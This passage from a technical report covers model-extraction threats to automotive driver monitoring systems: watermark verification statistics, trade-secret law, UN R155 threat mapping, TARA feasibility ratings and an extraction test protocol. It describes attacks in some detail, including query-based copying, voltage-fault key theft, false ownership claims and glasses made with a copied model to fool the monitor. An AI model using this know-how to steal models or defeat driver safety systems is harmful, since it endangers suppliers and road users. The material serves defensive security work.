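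Games suit this method because the AI can compile its version and compare it with the original. An attacker with a readable copy of the firmware can make the same comparison. Neither report covers ECUs, where the software runs on unusual chips and documentation is scarce, so AI may save less work there. But a security lead should no longer assume that an attacker would need months of expert work to uncover a model format, a hidden diagnostic function or a password in the code.

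Decompiling firmware doesn't decrypt anything, and if the key is in a hardware slot, even someone who understands the firmware perfectly learns only how the ECU uses the key. As decompilation gets easier, there is therefore more reason to encrypt the firmware as well as the weights, and to remove every secret from the code.

### If the cryptography itself weakens

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, aren't affected.

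A supplier can't tell from this statement whether its update chain is at risk, but it can list which algorithms it uses for signatures and which for encrypting content keys, because the consequences of failure differ. If signatures fail, an attacker can install software that reads out the model, and can also tamper with the car. If the encryption of content keys fails, anyone who recorded an update package can open it, even years later. Tesla's computer uses elliptic-curve cryptography for both, and it is unclear from the statement whether that family is among the weak ones.

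Cars stay in use much longer than phones, and the code that checks the first signature at start-up is normally in read-only memory, which no OTA update can change. New designs should allow for a second signature that uses a post-quantum standard and let the backend replace the other algorithms through updates. For existing cars, the supplier can at least limit who can download packages, so that fewer people have old packages to decrypt later.

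### Replacing a stolen model

After a theft, the supplier can train a new model and send it to the fleet. Attacks prepared on the stolen copy can then become less effective, because the new model has different weak spots, but how much less depends on how different the new model is. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports that attacks prepared on a copy worked less well against the original as more of the copy's layers were retrained. Although the experiment changed the copy rather than the original, the result suggests that retraining only the last layers of a DMS would leave many prepared attacks working.

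Even a thorough replacement may not be enough. In the traffic-sign experiments, a copy that seldom agreed with its target was still good enough to prepare attacks on it. The supplier should try the known attacks on the new model before releasing it.

The supplier also has to fix the leak before sending out a new model, or the thief can take that one the same way. The ECU should refuse to reinstall the old version, although an owner can still keep it by disconnecting the antenna. Even after the update, the thief has a working copy of the old model, with the benefit of the supplier's recordings, labels and design work.

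## Can an owner prove that another company's model was copied?

An owner can gather strong statistical evidence of copying, but only with inputs on which an honest competitor's model would be unlikely to give the same answers. Agreement on ordinary pictures proves little, because any two accurate models agree on most of them. If a thief uses a stolen model file unchanged, the owner can prove it by comparing the weights, if given access to them. A substitute trained on the original model's answers to queries has different weights, so the owner has to compare how the two models behave.

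### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner puts into the model before release. The owner chooses a set of trigger inputs, gives each a secret wrong answer and trains the model to return those answers. For example, a picture of a truck with a faint pattern over it might have the secret answer "frog".

A fingerprint requires no change to the model, because the owner measures it after training. One kind uses the model's decision boundaries. The owner searches for slightly altered pictures that the model and its copies misjudge in the same way, but that independent models don't. The other kind uses the training data. Pictures a model was trained on tend to lie further from its decision boundaries than new pictures do, and a copy can inherit this difference.

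Training-data fingerprints can lead an owner to accuse a company that copied nothing. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one such method to score independent models and copies. On CIFAR-10, the highest score for an independent model was 90% and the lowest for a copy was 73%, so no threshold could separate the two groups. The method fails when two companies train on similar data, which driver monitoring suppliers are likely to do because they all film drivers to meet the same Euro NCAP conditions.

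### How strong is a match?

Verification is a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis is that the rival developed its model independently and matches each secret answer only by chance, with probability $p$. The owner shows the rival's model $n$ triggers and alleges copying if at least $k$ answers match. An innocent model reaches that threshold with probability

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

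Suppose an unrelated model matches each trigger with probability 0.1 and the owner uses 20 triggers. The model would match two triggers on average, and the chance of it matching at least eight is 0.00042, or about 1 in 2,400. This is how often an unrelated model would produce such a result, which is different from the probability that a particular rival's model is unrelated.

The calculation assumes that the triggers are independent, that 0.1 is right for all of them, and that the owner fixed the triggers and the threshold before testing a single suspect. Small departures matter a lot:

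| Situation | Chance of a false accusation |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.04% |
| The true match probability is 0.2 | 3.2% |
| The true match probability is 0.3 | 23% |
| The 20 triggers are four groups of five near-copies, and each group matches or fails together | 5.2% |
| The owner tests 100 innocent rivals and accuses any that reaches eight | 4.1% |

The owner therefore has to measure $p$ on models known to be independent, and those models should do the same job as the suspect's model equally well.

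### Why ordinary watermarks disappear

A watermark survives when a thief copies the model file, because the weights are the same, but it often disappears when the thief trains a substitute on the model's answers. The original network can learn the triggers with units it hardly uses for normal pictures. The attacker's queries contain no triggers, so the answers contain almost no information about those units, and the substitute learns the task without the watermark.

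Entangled watermarking adds a training penalty that makes the network represent the watermark's triggers and ordinary pictures with the same internal features. A substitute model that learns the task should therefore also learn the watermark.

Rehearsal-based designs simulate the theft during training. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, start with a watermarked target, with weights $\theta_T$, and a simulated copy without a watermark, with weights $\theta_S$. They train the copy for one step on the target's answers to normal pictures, then check whether it gives the secret answers to the triggers. The penalty for failing, $L_{\text{mark}}$, depends on the target's weights, because the target's answers shaped the copy. They can therefore adjust the target to make the next copy more likely to inherit the watermark:

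$$\theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{mark}}\big(\theta_S(\theta_T)\big)}{\partial\theta_T}+\alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_T}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the normal task. An earlier rehearsal method, SSW, adjusts the triggers first and then retrains the target on them.

The table shows the share of triggers for which a copy gave the secret answer. The attacker made 50,000 queries for the two CIFAR sets.

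| Watermark | CIFAR-10, scores | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Entangled (EWE) | 15.0% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| SSW, trained from scratch | 89.6% | 72.4% | 34.8% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 68.7% |

Rehearsal explains most of the gain. With the same triggers but no rehearsal, only 3.7% survived on CIFAR-10 when the attacker saw scores. The watermark lowered the target's accuracy by about half a percentage point. It also survived when the thief copied the copy and when the copy's weights were rounded to 4 bits.

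These results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated thief and the real one normally used the same architecture and the same images. Trigger survival fell to 80.5% when the real thief used a vision transformer instead. It fell further, to 73.9% on CIFAR-10, when Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the target's scores and the correct labels, and the result varied widely between runs. This last test is more realistic, since a rival DMS supplier would have correct labels for its own recordings.

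The triggers are also far from independent. On CIFAR-10, all 500 were images of trucks with the same pattern over them and the same secret answer, "frog". A model that mistakes one for a frog will probably mistake many others, so 500 matches are much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Models without the watermark matched only 0.3% of the triggers on average, but that average comes from just five runs.

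### Marking a model that is already in a device

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, add watermarks to finished models in phone apps. These models normally can't be changed or trained further. Their tool extracts the model, rebuilds it in a form that allows changes, and calculates new weights for one of its last layers. If $X$ holds that layer's inputs for the triggers, $Y'$ the outputs that would give the secret answers and $b$ the layer's offsets, the new weights are

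$$W'=X^{+}(Y'-b),$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the closest available solution when no exact one exists.

The tool watermarked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. Most failures came from apps that resisted repackaging or encrypted their models in unfamiliar ways. In separate experiments on four public datasets, the watermark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when plenty of suitable data was available. With no original data, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 12.8 points, with the largest drop on traffic signs.

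Huang and colleagues allege copying when at least 40% of triggers match. They chose this threshold after testing 100 watermarked and 100 clean models. Even if none of 100 clean models reaches a threshold, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

In the THEMIS paper, between 83% and 94% of the triggers survived three extraction attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the T2S experiments, where a similar attack removed almost all of an ordinary watermark. The two papers used different models and triggers, and the THEMIS paper doesn't explain why its watermarks survived so well. A supplier should repeat the test on its own network before relying on either result.

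Because the method needs no retraining, a supplier could give each car maker a differently marked version and find out whose copy leaked, but each version would need its own safety tests. A thief could use the same method to add a second watermark and claim the model. The owner can guard against this by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and its triggers with a trusted timestamping service before release.

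### How a false claim can succeed

A timestamp doesn't stop a dishonest accuser who prepares early enough. Liu and colleagues showed how such an accuser can win against a company that copied nothing. The accuser trains a model, alters pictures until that model and several others misjudge them, and registers the pictures as its secret triggers. A competitor's later model often makes the same mistakes, for the same reason that an attack prepared on a substitute model can fool its target.

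Liu and colleagues tested six watermark and fingerprint schemes with 100 triggers each. An independent CIFAR-10 model with a different architecture and different training pictures matched 94% of the false triggers when any wrong answer counted, and 69% when the accuser had to name the wrong answer in advance. Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible threshold to be midway between the match rates of typical independent models and typical copies. The false claims exceeded that threshold for every scheme and dataset. They also succeeded against Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service, which matched 68% of the triggers in five of the schemes. An independent model with that match rate would almost always match at least 8 of 20 triggers.

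Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes, plus the time to train the models. A model with only 75% accuracy was enough to accuse a CIFAR-10 model with 86%. But the accuser needed data similar to the suspect's, and infrared pictures of drivers are harder to get than public photographs.

*FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a targeted fingerprint meant to resist false claims. More generally, a neutral expert can run the triggers on models known to be independent and reject the claim if those also appear to be copies. Training such models for driver monitoring would be expensive, but the expert could instead test DMS units from several unrelated suppliers. A company that fears false accusations can also train its model to resist altered pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this cut the match rate from 94% to 33% but lowered accuracy by three points.

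### Testing a rival's DMS

A limited search found no published test of watermark verification on a DMS. All the experiments above submitted digital pictures and read the model's outputs directly. An owner who buys a rival's car to test it faces the same obstacles as an attacker, including a camera link that may reject injected pictures. If it does, the triggers would have to work as physical objects under infrared light.

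The car may show only whether it gave a warning, so chance matches are common. If an unrelated DMS gave the expected response to half of the triggers, the owner would need at least 18 matches out of 20 to keep the risk of a false accusation near 0.02%. A copy that kept 74% of the triggers, about the share in the T2S test with true labels, would reach 18 only 8% of the time. With 100 triggers, the threshold for the same risk is 68, and the copy would reach it more than 90% of the time. Testing 100 triggers would take about half an hour at the 18.5 seconds per look used in EU approval tests, so finding triggers that work reliably through a lens is a bigger problem than time.

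Safety also limits the choice of trigger. A trigger that makes the system judge a distracted driver attentive is a backdoor, and a driver who discovered it could use it to avoid warnings. The supplier should rule out any trigger that can suppress or delay a warning. A trigger that causes a false warning is less dangerous, but it annoys drivers and may lead them to switch the system off. The safest triggers are pictures that no cabin camera would produce, with secret answers that the warning logic ignores. Because these answers don't affect the rival's warnings, the owner can check for them only with direct access to the rival's network.

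Checking whether a driver monitoring system (DMS) model was copied will probably take two stages. The owner first buys the rival's product and looks for mistakes that both models make on natural but unusual inputs, which requires no watermark. If enough mistakes match, the owner can ask a court to let a neutral expert run the watermark's secret triggers on the rival's network itself. The owner should keep some triggers in reserve, because a rival who sees one can train its model to answer differently.

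### What the law asks

Even convincing evidence of copying doesn't show that the copying was illegal. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that learning from a model's outputs may not infringe copyright. Owners therefore rely mainly on trade-secret law.

US law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, considers that the weights of leading AI models easily qualify. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a similar test, which includes taking "reasonable steps" to keep the information secret. Encryption, locked debug ports and confidentiality agreements therefore also give a DMS supplier legal evidence that it took such steps, while shipping readable weights weakens its case.

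EU and US trade secret law both permit reverse engineering. The EU directive allows a person to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in that person's possession, unless a valid legal duty restricts this. Under US law, reverse engineering isn't an "improper means" of learning a secret. A rival who buys a car and records its warnings is probably acting lawfully in both places, and so is a model owner who tests the rival's car. Reading an encrypted model out of a purchased ECU is less clearly lawful, because breaking the protection may violate other laws.

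A contract can forbid reverse engineering, but someone who buys a used car usually has no contract with the DMS supplier. Contract terms alone may also not be enough to protect a model as a trade secret. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy told Bloomberg Government, in *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, that an AI released to the public with a "no reverse engineering" clause is still easy to ascertain and shouldn't really be a trade secret.

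Courts haven't settled how this applies to extraction by query. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published US decision that directly addressed the question. In February 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway, accusing it of using crafted questions to obtain the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's model. Pathway replied that questioning a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the case ended early. The dispute was over instructions, not a copied model.

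The closest precedent Tishler discusses is *Compulife v. Newman*, which a US appeals court decided in 2020. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. By that reasoning, a company that sends 200,000 automated queries to a backend faces greater legal risk than a driver who looks up and down in a parked car.

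An owner has a clearer case when files were stolen. In January 2026 a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information, according to the business association EACCNY. But the owner still has to connect the theft to the accused company. Law360 reports in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* that a California judge dismissed xAI's suit because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

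A watermark could help make that connection. Tishler expects some defendants to say that they used another company's answers only to check their own model. Checking wouldn't normally teach a model someone else's secret triggers, so a strong match would undermine that defence. A match could also matter when a car maker unknowingly buys a copied DMS. US law can hold a later user liable if it knew or had reason to know that someone had misappropriated the secret, and the EU directive has a similar rule. Once the owner sends the car maker dated test results from a neutral expert, the car maker will find it harder to claim that it had no reason to know.

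## What do vehicle rules require, and how is the risk rated?

Trade-secret law helps a model's owner after someone has copied the model, whereas vehicle approval rules apply before a new type of car can be sold. To get approval, a car maker has to convince an authority that it has dealt with cybersecurity risks. The main rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. One of the threats listed in Regulation 155 comes close to model extraction, though the regulation doesn't mention AI models.

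### Is copying by query a listed threat?

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats and their mitigations. Threat 19.1 is "Extraction of copyright or proprietary software from vehicle systems (product piracy)". Its mitigation, M7, is access control that protects the vehicle's data and code. Extracting a model file from an ECU fits this entry well, and other entries cover steps that might lead to it.

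| Route to a copy | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model file in the ECU | 19.1, extraction of proprietary software | M7, access control |
| Stealing the key that decrypts the model | 19.3, extraction of cryptographic keys | M11, secure key storage |
| Using a debug port or developer password left in production | 28.2, remainders from development | M23, good development practice |
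| Recording the update package on its way to the car | 7.1, interception | M12, protection of confidential data |
| Copying the model from the backend as an employee | 3.1, abuse of privileges by staff | M1, controls against insiders |
| Training a substitute on the DMS's answers | None that clearly fits | Whatever is proportionate |

The last route seems to fall outside 19.1 when the attacker uses only the warnings. The phrase "extraction from vehicle systems" suggests that something leaves the vehicle, and an attacker who films a dashboard takes no software. Access control also makes little sense as a defence against an owner who is entitled to see the warning. There is still an argument for including this route, because the heading above 19.1 covers vehicle "data/code", which is wider than software, and "product piracy" is a fair description of selling a substitute model. An attacker who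 reads live gaze angles through a function meant for the supplier's engineers is harder to classify, because that person takes data without permission and access control is the right defence.

The choice of reading affects how much freedom the car maker has. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires an exhaustive risk assessment that considers every threat in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". An authority must refuse approval if the car maker skipped a listed threat. If a threat is unlisted, the car maker first decides whether the risk is relevant. It can't easily dismiss copying on the grounds that only companies lose money, since the regulation defines risk as potential harm "to the organization or to an individual". The text doesn't specify whether "the organization" includes a supplier.

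Even if query copying falls under 19.1, access control alone won't satisfy the regulation. Paragraph 7.3.4 requires another appropriate mitigation where the listed one isn't sufficient, and removing gaze angles from the production software would be a reasonable choice. The safest course is to list query copying in the risk assessment as a separate threat beside 19.1, which adds one line and avoids a dispute over whether 19.1 covers it.

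The regulation gives backend models less protection. It covers servers used to attack a vehicle or obtain vehicle data, but a partner who copies a fault-prediction model by querying it is using the service much as the car maker intended.

### Duties that reach the supplier

Only a vehicle manufacturer can get approval under Regulation 155, as the Vehicle Certification Agency points out, so a DMS supplier meets the regulation through its customers. Paragraph 7.3.2 requires the manufacturer to identify and manage supplier-related risks. The approval authority checks that the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information through the supply chain. The agency expects manufacturers to pass security requirements down to suppliers, and warns that these may differ between manufacturers. If information is proprietary, the manufacturer or supplier must still give the authority enough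 to carry out its checks, and the authority must treat it as confidential.

Suppliers may eventually be able to get separate approvals for their components. The UK proposed this in April 2026, and a UN working group set up a subgroup to develop the idea, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan asked whether the proposal would include ECUs that belong to the vehicle's basic architecture. That question is still open, so it's unclear whether a factory-fitted DMS would qualify.

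Paragraph 7.3.6 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval to verify that the security measures work. It doesn't specify how many queries a test attacker should get or how closely a copied model may match the original, so the supplier and car maker have to choose their own pass mark for extraction. The approval authority also tests a sample of the measures itself, concentrating on risks that the car maker rated as high. If the car maker rates model copying as low, there is a good chance that no outsider will test the defences against it.

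Under paragraph 7.4.1, the car maker must report its monitoring results at least once a year and confirm that its mitigations are still effective. Mitigations for a DMS model could stop being effective if someone publishes an attack on the ECU's chip, finds a way to copy the model with fewer queries, or leaks the model file. The car maker will usually need the supplier to check for all three.

The monitoring has to continue after production ends, until no cars of that type remain in use. In May 2026 Germany asked for guidance on the legal basis for duties after production ends, and on what happens if a manufacturer has stopped operating by then. A supply contract should therefore state how many years the supplier will keep reviewing the model's protection. Regulation 155 also requires monitoring to respect the privacy of owners and drivers, which in the EU applies in addition to the limits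 on keeping driver data.

### What the other rules add

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, by the testing company UL, summarises its requirements. The car maker has to establish the integrity and authenticity of each update, check that it is compatible with the vehicle, and identify any effect on the vehicle's approval. A new model sent out after a theft would need the same checks. A signed but unencrypted package could pass them. The duty to protect confidential data in transit comes instead from mitigation M12 in Regulation 155.

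ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles*, 2021) is the industry standard for the engineering work behind Regulation 155. It is voluntary and doesn't prescribe specific technology. The most relevant part here is its method for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which a company lists what could go wrong and rates how likely and how severe each problem would be. Backend servers are outside the standard's scope, although a company may consider them.

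ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the risk that errors or shortcomings in a road vehicle's AI make it behave unsafely, so it does little to prevent copying. It becomes relevant when a defence against copying changes a model's answers, because the supplier then has to show that the altered model is still safe.

**The EU AI Act** comes closest to naming model extraction, but its cybersecurity article doesn't apply directly to a DMS. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI to guard, where appropriate, against "confidentiality attacks", which plausibly include extraction. However, vehicles are listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts products in that section from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle approval laws.

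The 2026 reform appears to leave this arrangement in place. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July and changed the AI Act, the aviation safety regulation and the machinery regulation. It didn't amend the vehicle approval laws. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission can now also limit the AI Act where sector laws contain similar AI requirements, which makes direct application seem even less likely. Another new provision, in force since 2 August, aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026). This provision doesn't fill the gap, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation.

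China has its own mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495. A limited search found no published analysis of whether it treats model copying differently from Regulation 155. A supplier that sells there should ask the car maker which requirements apply and not assume the UN list does.

### How a TARA rates feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434 lets a company choose how to rate the ease of an attack, and gives three example methods. The most detailed adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values:

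| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

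A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The other two methods are unsuitable for a model inside a car. One is based only on the attacker's position, and rates attacks over a network as high and attacks that need physical access as very low. The other uses a formula from a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 with this formula, while anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. A DMS with an open debug port would therefore get the same rating as one with a well-tested secure chip. If a company acts only on risk values of 3 or more, neither method would lead it to protect the model against the car's owner.

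The points method also has a weakness, because the result depends heavily on which attacker the analyst assumes. The first person to attack a chip may need months to find the right place and moment to disturb it, while someone following a published procedure needs days. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, a fault attack on an update check scores 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for a follower, which raises its feasibility rating from very low to high. They recommend basing the rating on the follower, since cars can stay in service for well over a decade.

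### Rating two attacks on a DMS model

In this illustrative TARA, the asset is a trained gaze network that is identical in every car of a given type, and the property to protect is its confidentiality. The two threat scenarios are that someone makes a substitute that imitates the network or that someone obtains its weights.

In the bench query attack, the attacker buys a used DMS unit, feeds it recorded cabin images and reads the gaze angles through an engineering function that the supplier forgot to remove. In the chip-level attack, the attacker disturbs the ECU's supply voltage during start-up, as the Berlin researchers did with Tesla's computer, and gets the key that decrypts the weights. The points for the query attack are estimates, while those for the chip-level attack are Breier and Hou's reference values for a voltage fault on a chip without specific countermeasures.

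| Factor | Query attack, first attacker | Query attack, follower | Chip attack, first attacker | Chip attack, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 6 months: 17 | 1 month: 4 | 1 month: 4 | 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
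| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **27** | **11** | **14** | **8** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **High** | **Medium** | **High** |

The window of opportunity is unlimited throughout because an attacker can use any unit of the same type, including one from a scrapyard. Knowledge scores zero because Breier and Hou don't count secrecy about the design as protection unless there is evidence that an attacker couldn't recover the information from a purchased unit. The unit may contain everything the attacker needs, so a supplier may not be justified in entering "confidential" here, which would score 7 points.

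The elapsed-time scale has a large jump in the middle. If the first query attacker needed four weeks instead of five, the total would fall from 27 to 14 and the rating would go straight from very low to medium. Nobody can estimate the time for an untried attack that precisely. The one-month estimate for the follower is also uncertain, though filming volunteers and training the substitute would take a while even with good instructions.

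Under the standard's example rule, a threat scenario is as feasible as its easiest attack path. If the threat is losing the model by either route, removing the gaze angles doesn't lower the rating while the chip attack stays at 8 points. Measuring the chip's emissions would score at least 29 with an expert, specialised equipment and more than six months, so it doesn't affect the rating. If anyone posts the weights online, the next person only has to download them, which scores zero on every factor.

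Breier and Hou would let a supplier claim more points for added countermeasures only with evidence, and a description of the countermeasures doesn't count. How much evidence they require depends on the impact and on whether the result is useful beyond the attacked unit, as it is for a model that every car shares. A written argument is enough for negligible impact, and a summary of an evaluation is enough for moderate impact. For major or severe impact, the supplier needs reviewable test results from production-like hardware.

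This scheme covers attacks on hardware and debug ports, not queries themselves, and it isn't part of the standard. Breier and Hou checked it against ten published attacks on automotive components. All ten had succeeded, so the check can't show how often the scheme would require unnecessary tests. Seven of the attacks went through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update function, and only four targeted a cryptographic calculation. This is another reason to prioritize debug ports over emissions.

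### Whose harm counts

Impact is harder to rate than feasibility. ISO/SAE 21434 has four impact categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and four levels, from negligible to severe. But it defines a damage scenario as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or vehicle function and affects a road user. Road users include passengers, pedestrians and vehicle owners, but not a company that makes driver monitoring software.

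| Illustrative damage scenario | Who suffers | Impact | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver sleeps during hands-free driving, wearing glasses designed with the copy, and the car crashes | People in and around the car | Safety, severe | Yes |
| The car maker suspends hands-free driving until the supplier has replaced the model | Owners | Operational, moderate | Yes |
| The copy reveals that someone appeared in the training videos | A test driver | Privacy, moderate | Doubtful, because the harm doesn't clearly involve a vehicle |
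| A rival sells a DMS based on the copy | The supplier | Financial, major | Only if the company adds a category |

The standard's example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces, combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
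| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a TARA counts only harm to road users, piracy has negligible impact and a risk value of 1, however easy the attack. If the company adds a commercial category and rates the supplier's loss as major, the follower's chip attack has a risk value of 4. Breier and Hou confirm that the standard allows companies to add categories for their own assets. Companies should add one for piracy, because Regulation 155 lists product piracy as a threat and counts harm to an organisation. They should show the commercial rating separately, so that an authority can see which risks endanger people.

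The crash scenario counts without any addition, but the analyst has to rate the whole attack path, in which the attacker copies the model and then uses the copy to make glasses that fool the original. This would take an expert with specialised equipment up to six months, which scores 27 points and gives a very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. If the attacker then sells the glasses, a buyer needs no time, skill or equipment, so the feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5. A value of 5 would be hard to defend today because no demonstration of such glasses has been published, but a value of 2 is hardly safer because it assumes that nobody will ever sell them. The supplier can narrow the range by trying the attack on its own system.

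Stealing the model may add nothing to the safety risk if a simpler attack already works. Suppose glasses with eyes printed on them fool the DMS. In Breier and Hou's terms, this path dominates the copying path, because it leads to the same crash and is no harder on any of the five factors. Once the supplier fixes the simpler weakness, the analyst has to rate the copying path again. If the company also counts commercial loss, the model needs protection anyway because, unlike the glasses, a copy can help a rival build a product.

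A supplier and a car maker may also disagree about impact because they know different things. Song, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, propose that the car maker re-rate the supplier's impact ratings for the whole vehicle. In their example of a virtual electric car, the rating for unintended acceleration dropped from severe to major because another computer could intervene, while the rating for a failed software update rose from negligible to major. The adjustment accounts for vehicle type, backup systems and local regulation, but not for a supplier's commercial loss. A supplier that wants this loss counted should agree on an extra impact category with the car maker before the rating starts.

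Re-rating one vehicle at a time can also miss a risk that spans several car makers. Suppose a supplier sells nearly the same gaze network to two of them. The first uses it for hands-free driving, where fooling it could have severe consequences. The second uses it only for a warning that the driver can switch off, and reasonably rates the impact as negligible. The second car maker then has little reason to pay for a hardened ECU, and an attacker can extract the network from its cars to prepare an attack on the first car maker's vehicles. The supplier may be the only company that knows both cars share the network, so it should keep its own TARA and protect every version for the highest impact any customer assigns.

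## How do you test whether a model resists extraction?

A risk rating should be based on test results, but a failed attack is weak evidence of resistance unless the attack was strong. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks using generated images produced much worse copies of the model than attacks using original images. A supplier who tested only with generated images would have thought the model much harder to copy than it was.

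Developers have often tested their defences against attacks that were too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences against inputs altered to fool a model, although the developers had already tried attacks adapted to their defences. Defences against copying have had the same problem. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for language models against an attacker who gives the most useful answers more weight in training. The resulting copies were roughly 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than those of an attacker who weighted every answer equally. The weighting required no extra queries, so a more ambitious attacker could probably do better. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that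 a defence can look effective right after the copying and fail once the attacker trains the copy further.

### What published attacks leave out

Most published results on extraction attacks aren't comparable, so a supplier can't just pick the strongest attack from the literature. In their study of 47 papers on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues compare two attacks only if both assume the same attacker knowledge. They distinguish four kinds of attacker data, three kinds of output, and whether the substitute has the target's architecture, which makes 24 combinations. No combination has more than 11 papers, and a quarter of them have none.

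Many papers also omit details that affect the result. Only a minority define their threat model explicitly, and some of those include experiments that don't match it. Just 7 of the 47 papers report whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and 18 report this for the substitute, which can need far fewer queries if it is pre-trained. No measure of success appears in all 47 papers.

Researchers also confuse the query budget with the number of queries an attack needs. The budget is a limit set by money, time or the service. An attack with a budget of 50,000 queries may stop improving after 10,000, but readers can't tell if the paper reports only the budget.

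Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state the attacker's data, outputs, architecture, starting models and budget before experiments begin. The budget should ideally include answers used to check the substitute. Researchers should compare the attack with earlier ones under the same assumptions, report accuracy and fidelity together, and remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Oliynyk and colleagues also encourage researchers to test attacks against real services and current defences, and to publish failed attempts.

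It observes that most papers assume an attacker who knows little, but that attacks assuming more knowledge are better for finding a defence's worst case. A supplier should therefore give its tester real infrared recordings of drivers, even if an outsider would struggle to get them.

### A test protocol

The following protocol applies those recommendations to a DMS or a backend model.

1. **Fix the attacker.** Write down what the attacker knows, which outputs the attacker sees and how many queries the attacker can make.
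2. **Measure the no-query baseline.** Build the best model this attacker could make from public data and public models, with as much effort as the attack will get.
3. **Attack with the defence off.** If the attack gains nothing here, it can't show that the defence works.
4. **Attack with the defence on.** Use several attacks that choose their queries and train their substitutes in different ways.
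5. **Let the tester adapt.** Give the tester the design and settings of the defence, and time to work around it.
6. **Plot fidelity against queries.** Repeat the attacks at several budgets, with the defence off and on.
7. **Record the side effects.** Count detected attacks, false alarms and any loss of DMS performance in the same configuration.

The table shows how a supplier might fill in the first step for an illustrative bench test.

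| Detail | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Pictures | Unlabelled infrared recordings of drivers who weren't in the target's training data |
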